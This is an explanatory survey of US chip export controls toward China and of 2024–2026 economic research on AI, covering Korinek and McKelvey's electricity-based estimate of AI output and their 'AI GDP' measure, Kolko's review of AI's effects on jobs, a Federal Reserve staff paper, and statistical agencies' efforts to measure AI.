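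Of Bown and Wang's four warnings, retaliation has the clearest support, since three examples occurred before they finished writing. Substitution has also happened. *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* (Ruwitch, December 2025) described a Chinese chip industry hurrying to escape its dependence on Western technology, and Beijing has since held back chips that its own companies wanted. China was already promoting substitution years before the Huawei listing, setting up major funding for domestic chipmakers in 2014 and adopting market-share targets for them in 2015. The controls added urgency and gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have preferred Nvidia.

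Overcapacity had not reached the most advanced chips by early 2026. The January rule requires sellers to show that exports to China will not take factory capacity away from American customers, a condition that would be pointless in a glut. Scarcity also makes a lost Chinese sale less costly than it looked in 2020, because Nvidia can sell many of the chips to other customers. Toolmakers cannot do the same when a Chinese factory was the only buyer for a machine. A glut remains more likely in legacy chips, because Chinese firms have concentrated their investment there.

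### Use by policymakers

Bown's analyses have reached officials mainly through his own testimony and government service. He testified before the House of Representatives in 2019 and took up his State Department post after the main controls and the CHIPS Act were in place. The appointment shows that the Biden administration wanted his advice, but it is not evidence that he changed a chip rule, since the Commerce Department handles export licensing.

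Bown (2026) interviewed Dan Kim, the former chief economist of the CHIPS programme, about subsidies, tariffs and export controls in *America's semiconductor policy and the AI race with China*, an April 2026 episode of *Trade Talks*. Martin Chorzempa, who had warned in 2019 that technology controls could backfire, commented on a draft of Bown and Wang's article.

The January 2026 rule shows little influence from the economic debate. Commerce justified it by the need to keep the United States ahead in technology and, in explaining it, cited no economic research. The law exempted the department from seeking public comments beforehand. The department estimated the paperwork for about 100 more licence applications a year, but not how much money American chipmakers would gain or lose from the rule.

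## 2024 to 2026: what AI does to growth and jobs

How much China loses by going without advanced chips depends on how much AI adds to an economy. Monica de Bolle of PIIE wrote about AI's economic effects in "Will AI save or sink the US economy?", a post on *RealTime Economics* that apparently dates from February 2024. Other PIIE fellows have since studied the subject at greater length, though not in blog posts. Anton Korinek wrote a working paper on the size of the AI sector with Patrick McKelvey of the Bank of Canada, and PIIE also published their shorter policy brief. Jed Kolko reviewed the research on AI and jobs for Brookings and discussed it in an interview.

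Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the American AI sector's output grows more than twentyfold a year, but Kolko finds hardly any effect of AI on employment. Both can be right, because Korinek and McKelvey are estimating what AI systems can produce, while Kolko is looking at what has happened to workers so far.

### Estimating AI production from electricity

The US national accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), have no line for AI. Spending on AI falls under cloud computing, software publishing, professional services and many other headings, as Highfill and Samuels of the BEA explain in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026). Korinek and McKelvey instead add up the computing itself in *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026).

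They begin with projections of the electricity that American AI data centres use. They use the mix of chips in those centres and the power each type draws to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by each type's hourly rental price. The result is what the computing would have cost if every company had rented it, so it includes the computing behind free chatbots, which have no sales to record.

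| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in H100 equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |

The second row gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more for each dollar.

As an informal check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. It puts spending growth at 166 percent in 2025, fairly close to the 142 percent they find for the United States. The gap is wider for 2024, with growth of 291 percent in the worldwide estimate and 145 percent in the U.S. one. They attribute the differences to the wider coverage of the sales data.

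Some of the computing goes to inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. The rest goes to research and to training new models. Companies publish very little about the split, so Korinek and McKelvey assume it is even.

### How the estimate adjusts for quality

Quality-adjusted output counts an improvement in a product as more output, even if the price stays the same. Statisticians have long made such adjustments for computers. In the US consumer price index, the price of a computer with standard 2005 features fell by three-quarters by 2018, although few people would still have wanted one, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist.

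For inference, Korinek and McKelvey use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Providers there charge by the token, which is roughly a word fragment. They group models by benchmark scores and follow the cheapest price in each group. That price fell by an average of 97 percent a year, so a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens from an equally capable model. But models' answers to test questions became about 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar bought only about 16 times as many answers (35 ÷ 2.2). Spending on inference grew almost 2.5-fold a year, so inference output grew about 39-fold a year.

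For training, they rely on research showing that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so each unit of computing does the work of nearly three from the year before. Capacity also tripled, so training output grew almost ninefold. The average of 39 and 9 is 24, which matches the 2,290 percent growth in AI production that they report for 2024.

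Their rounded lower bounds show how much each source of growth contributes. Each year, spending grew by more than 140 percent (to more than 2.4 times the previous year's level), computing capacity by more than 200 percent (more than 3 times) and quality-adjusted output by more than 2,000 percent (more than 21 times).

- Computing power per dollar rose 1.25 times (3 ÷ 2.4).
- Output per unit of computing power rose 7 times (21 ÷ 3).
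- Together with spending, these give the total: 2.4 × 1.25 × 7 = 21.

Better chips thus account for the smallest part of the growth and the quality adjustment for the largest, so the estimate's accuracy depends heavily on that adjustment. Official statisticians regard a quality-adjusted price fall of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional. If AI prices had fallen by 30 percent a year, the same spending would imply that output grew about 3.4-fold (2.4 ÷ 0.7) instead of 21-fold.

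The estimate also depends on how computing is assumed to be split between inference and training. At the paper's growth rates for each, output would grow about 16-fold if inference took a quarter of the computing and about 31-fold if it took three-quarters. The method also treats every price cut as a gain in efficiency, so if AI companies cut prices by accepting lower profit margins, the index would overstate output growth. Korinek and McKelvey assume that margins stayed roughly stable but acknowledge that they have little information about them.

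Still, they are right that growth would be extraordinary even under less generous assumptions. Computing capacity tripled each year, not counting better software.

### Why GDP shows so little of this growth

GDP counts final goods and services. When a law firm pays for AI to draft contracts, the cost of the AI is already part of what clients pay for legal work, so GDP does not count it again. A better AI model raises measured GDP only if it helps the firm provide more or better legal services.

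Falling prices hide more of the growth. Suppose the firm spends $1,000 on AI in each of two years. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that it would get 16 times as many answers in the second year, but its accounts would show the same $1,000. Computer chips followed a similar pattern for decades. Each generation offered so much more performance per dollar that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest.

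Korinek and McKelvey therefore propose a separate measure called AI GDP. They imagine that all data centres and AI laboratories stand on an island that imports its electricity and labour from the human economy and sells AI services back. AI GDP is the island's output minus those imports. For 2025 they add $110 billion of training, which they count as investment, to $164 billion of AI services. They then subtract about $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour. That leaves about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. The chips and buildings cancel out because the island buys them from outside. Korinek and McKelvey estimate the services figure by assuming that services bring in 1.5 times what the computing behind them costs.

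AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in 2025 at current prices and by more than 2,600 percent after the quality adjustment. In 2023 dollars, the adjusted figure for 2025 is $31 trillion, more than the US GDP of about $28 trillion in 2023. The figure means roughly that the AI output of 2025 would have cost $31 trillion at 2023 prices, not that AI outgrew the rest of the American economy in two years. At 2023 prices, customers would have bought only a small fraction of that output.

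The main reason not to read the measure as a gain in welfare is that quality adjustments, as Conversable Economist points out, follow what producers can make and don't directly account for what buyers think it is worth. Extra speed and power may be very useful up to a point but add little beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey have similar reservations, noting that people use powerful models for simple tasks and that high benchmark scores have not yet made AI useful across the whole economy. But many people value a free chatbot far more than any sales figure could show.

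They also calculate that the quality gains could have added at most 2 percentage points to US economic growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025, if all of them had passed directly into final goods and services. But they do not claim that mismeasurement of AI is large enough today to change the headline figures much. Earlier research supports their caution, since economists who looked for missing growth from the internet found some, but too little to explain the slowdown in productivity.

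Their case for a new measure concerns the future. Chips and the internet made workers more productive, so human time and attention limited the gains. AI could remove that limit by replacing workers. Customers would then compare the price of AI with a wage instead of with the price of last year's model, so the price might stop falling so fast and the growth in capacity would start to show up in GDP. The argument is plausible, but it cannot be tested with figures for 2023 to 2025, because AI had replaced few workers by then.

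*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI capacity could turn into economic growth on three paths to 2030. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth. On the extreme path, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP grows by 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Even 15 percent is far below the growth rate of AI GDP, which again suggests that only a small part of a gain in AI capacity may reach the wider economy.

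The Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, published those scenarios. Anthropic announced Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia, as one of the institute's founding hires, and he was working at the institute by the time his paper with McKelvey came out in May 2026. The paper's acknowledgements say he wrote it as a nonresident senior fellow at PIIE and a Virginia professor. Jack Clark, who leads the institute, says in the newsletter Import AI that Korinek did most of the research before joining. Anthropic gains if investors and governments believe that AI is growing explosively, but the estimates rest mainly on outside data about electricity, chips and prices, which other economists can check.

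### Kolko on jobs

Kolko was Under Secretary for Economic Affairs at the Commerce Department from 2022 to 2024, where he oversaw the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the Census Bureau. He now works at both PIIE and the investment firm Rokos Capital Management. His review of the research came out on 10 March 2026, the day of a conference that PIIE held with Yale's Budget Lab and the Hamilton Project, a Brookings programme. The review is on the Brookings website, and the Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) credits it to Kolko.

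Most of the studies Kolko covers rank occupations by "exposure", meaning how likely AI is to take over their tasks or help people do them, and then compare employment in the more and less exposed occupations. In EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), an interview of 19 July, he said that these comparisons mostly show no meaningful difference. AI was easy to see in investment, trade and share prices, and many studies of single firms or teams found large productivity gains, but there was little sign of it in the labour market as a whole.

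The best-known evidence of harm comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment among young workers fell more in occupations highly exposed to AI, while exposure made almost no difference for older workers. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used a government household survey and found that unemployment rose less among highly exposed workers than among others.

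These results do not strictly contradict each other. The ADP records are detailed enough to isolate narrow age groups, but the household survey is too small for that. Companies could be hiring fewer young programmers without visibly affecting unemployment among workers exposed to AI as a whole.

Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that AI caused the drop. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November. They think rising interest rates fit the dates better. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, also calls the timing somewhat surprising, because AI models could do very little in 2022.

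Highfill and Samuels's results depend on such choices. In their main model, AI is associated with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, the reverse of what the ADP records suggest. When they assumed a different date for AI becoming widespread, the results were less robust, and AI also appeared to reduce the need for labour.

Kolko's review for Brookings gives further reasons for caution. Exposed occupations differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. More of them allow remote work, for example, and employers overhired in some of them during the pandemic. Researchers also disagree about which occupations are exposed. Many clerical workers, for example, make little use of AI now but do work that it could take over. Company statements are unreliable too, since a chief executive would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit to overhiring.

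He gives equal weight to the reasons why a small effect today is weak evidence about the future. Fewer than one in five American firms used AI at all when he wrote the review. Large effects may come only once firms reorganise their work around AI, which can mean changing suppliers, replacing costly equipment and winning the agreement of managers whose own jobs are at risk. He expects this to take far less than a century but gives no date. AI also keeps improving, so a study may be out of date by the time it is published.

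Kolko does not say what result would change his mind. Judging by his objections, the gap between exposed and other occupations would need to open after firms adopted AI, appear under several measures of exposure, and persist after accounting for interest rates and remote work. He also wants more research on labour supply, meaning how much people want to work. AI could leave people more time for a job by freeing them from chores, or it could make leisure more attractive. The contraceptive pill transformed the labour market through labour supply, by changing women's decisions about education and careers.

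How much automation hurts workers also depends on how easily they can find other work. Competition from Chinese imports did lasting damage partly because the jobs it destroyed were concentrated in particular places. Clerical jobs are spread more evenly across the country, so Kolko thinks people who lose them may still find other work nearby. This even spread would help less if AI reduced hiring in many occupations at once.

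### The Federal Reserve's staff paper

A few months later, Federal Reserve Board economists reached a similar conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has so far had small, mixed effects on jobs and a small effect on overall productivity. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

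They report evidence that AI is affecting early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, whereas Kolko's review called claims of harm to particular groups premature. They are also firmer about the future. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, because it is spreading widely, leads to further inventions and is itself still improving.

The Fed economists accept the very fast technical progress behind Korinek and McKelvey's figures but still see small effects on the economy. They cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient each year, about the rate Korinek and McKelvey use for training.

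They do find a clear effect on prices. Demand from data centres has made memory chips and some other goods more expensive, and software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation. The rise in software prices also illustrates the measurement problem. If a company adds a useful AI feature and charges more for it, a price index that isn't adjusted for the improvement will count the whole increase as inflation.

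### Central banks and statistical agencies

Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to set up a satellite account for AI, a set of statistics kept beside the national accounts to track one sector in more detail. It could report spending, computing capacity and quality-adjusted output without changing how GDP is measured. They argue that finance ministries need these figures because governments rely heavily on wage taxes, and that revenue would shrink if AI replaced many workers. A ministry that wanted to tax AI instead would first need to know how large the sector is.

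Statistical agencies are working on the problem, but there is little evidence that they took the idea from PIIE. The BEA had started before the paper came out. In April 2026 its economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) wrote that little was known about the production of AI and called for reliable statistics on it. In June the BEA's director, Arora (2026), listed AI's impact on workers and productivity among the things agencies are trying to measure. Britain's Office for National Statistics is compiling an AI "thematic account", a tool with a similar purpose (ONS, *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in the UK Economy using a thematic account*, 2026).

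The Bank of Canada has the closest connection to the paper, since McKelvey works there and the bank published it in its own series in June. But staff research does not represent the views of the bank's Governing Council. The bank had already included limited productivity gains from AI in its projections by May, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of Canada Sees AI as Possible Boost to Country's Ailing Productivity* (2026). These projections affect interest rates, because a central bank that expects higher productivity can let the economy grow faster without fearing inflation.

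Korinek and McKelvey warn that central banks could miss a sudden change if they rely on statistics that barely register AI. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, raised a related concern in July 2026. In *AI and the global economy*, they write that AI raises demand and supply at the same time, which makes it harder to tell whether an economy is overheating.
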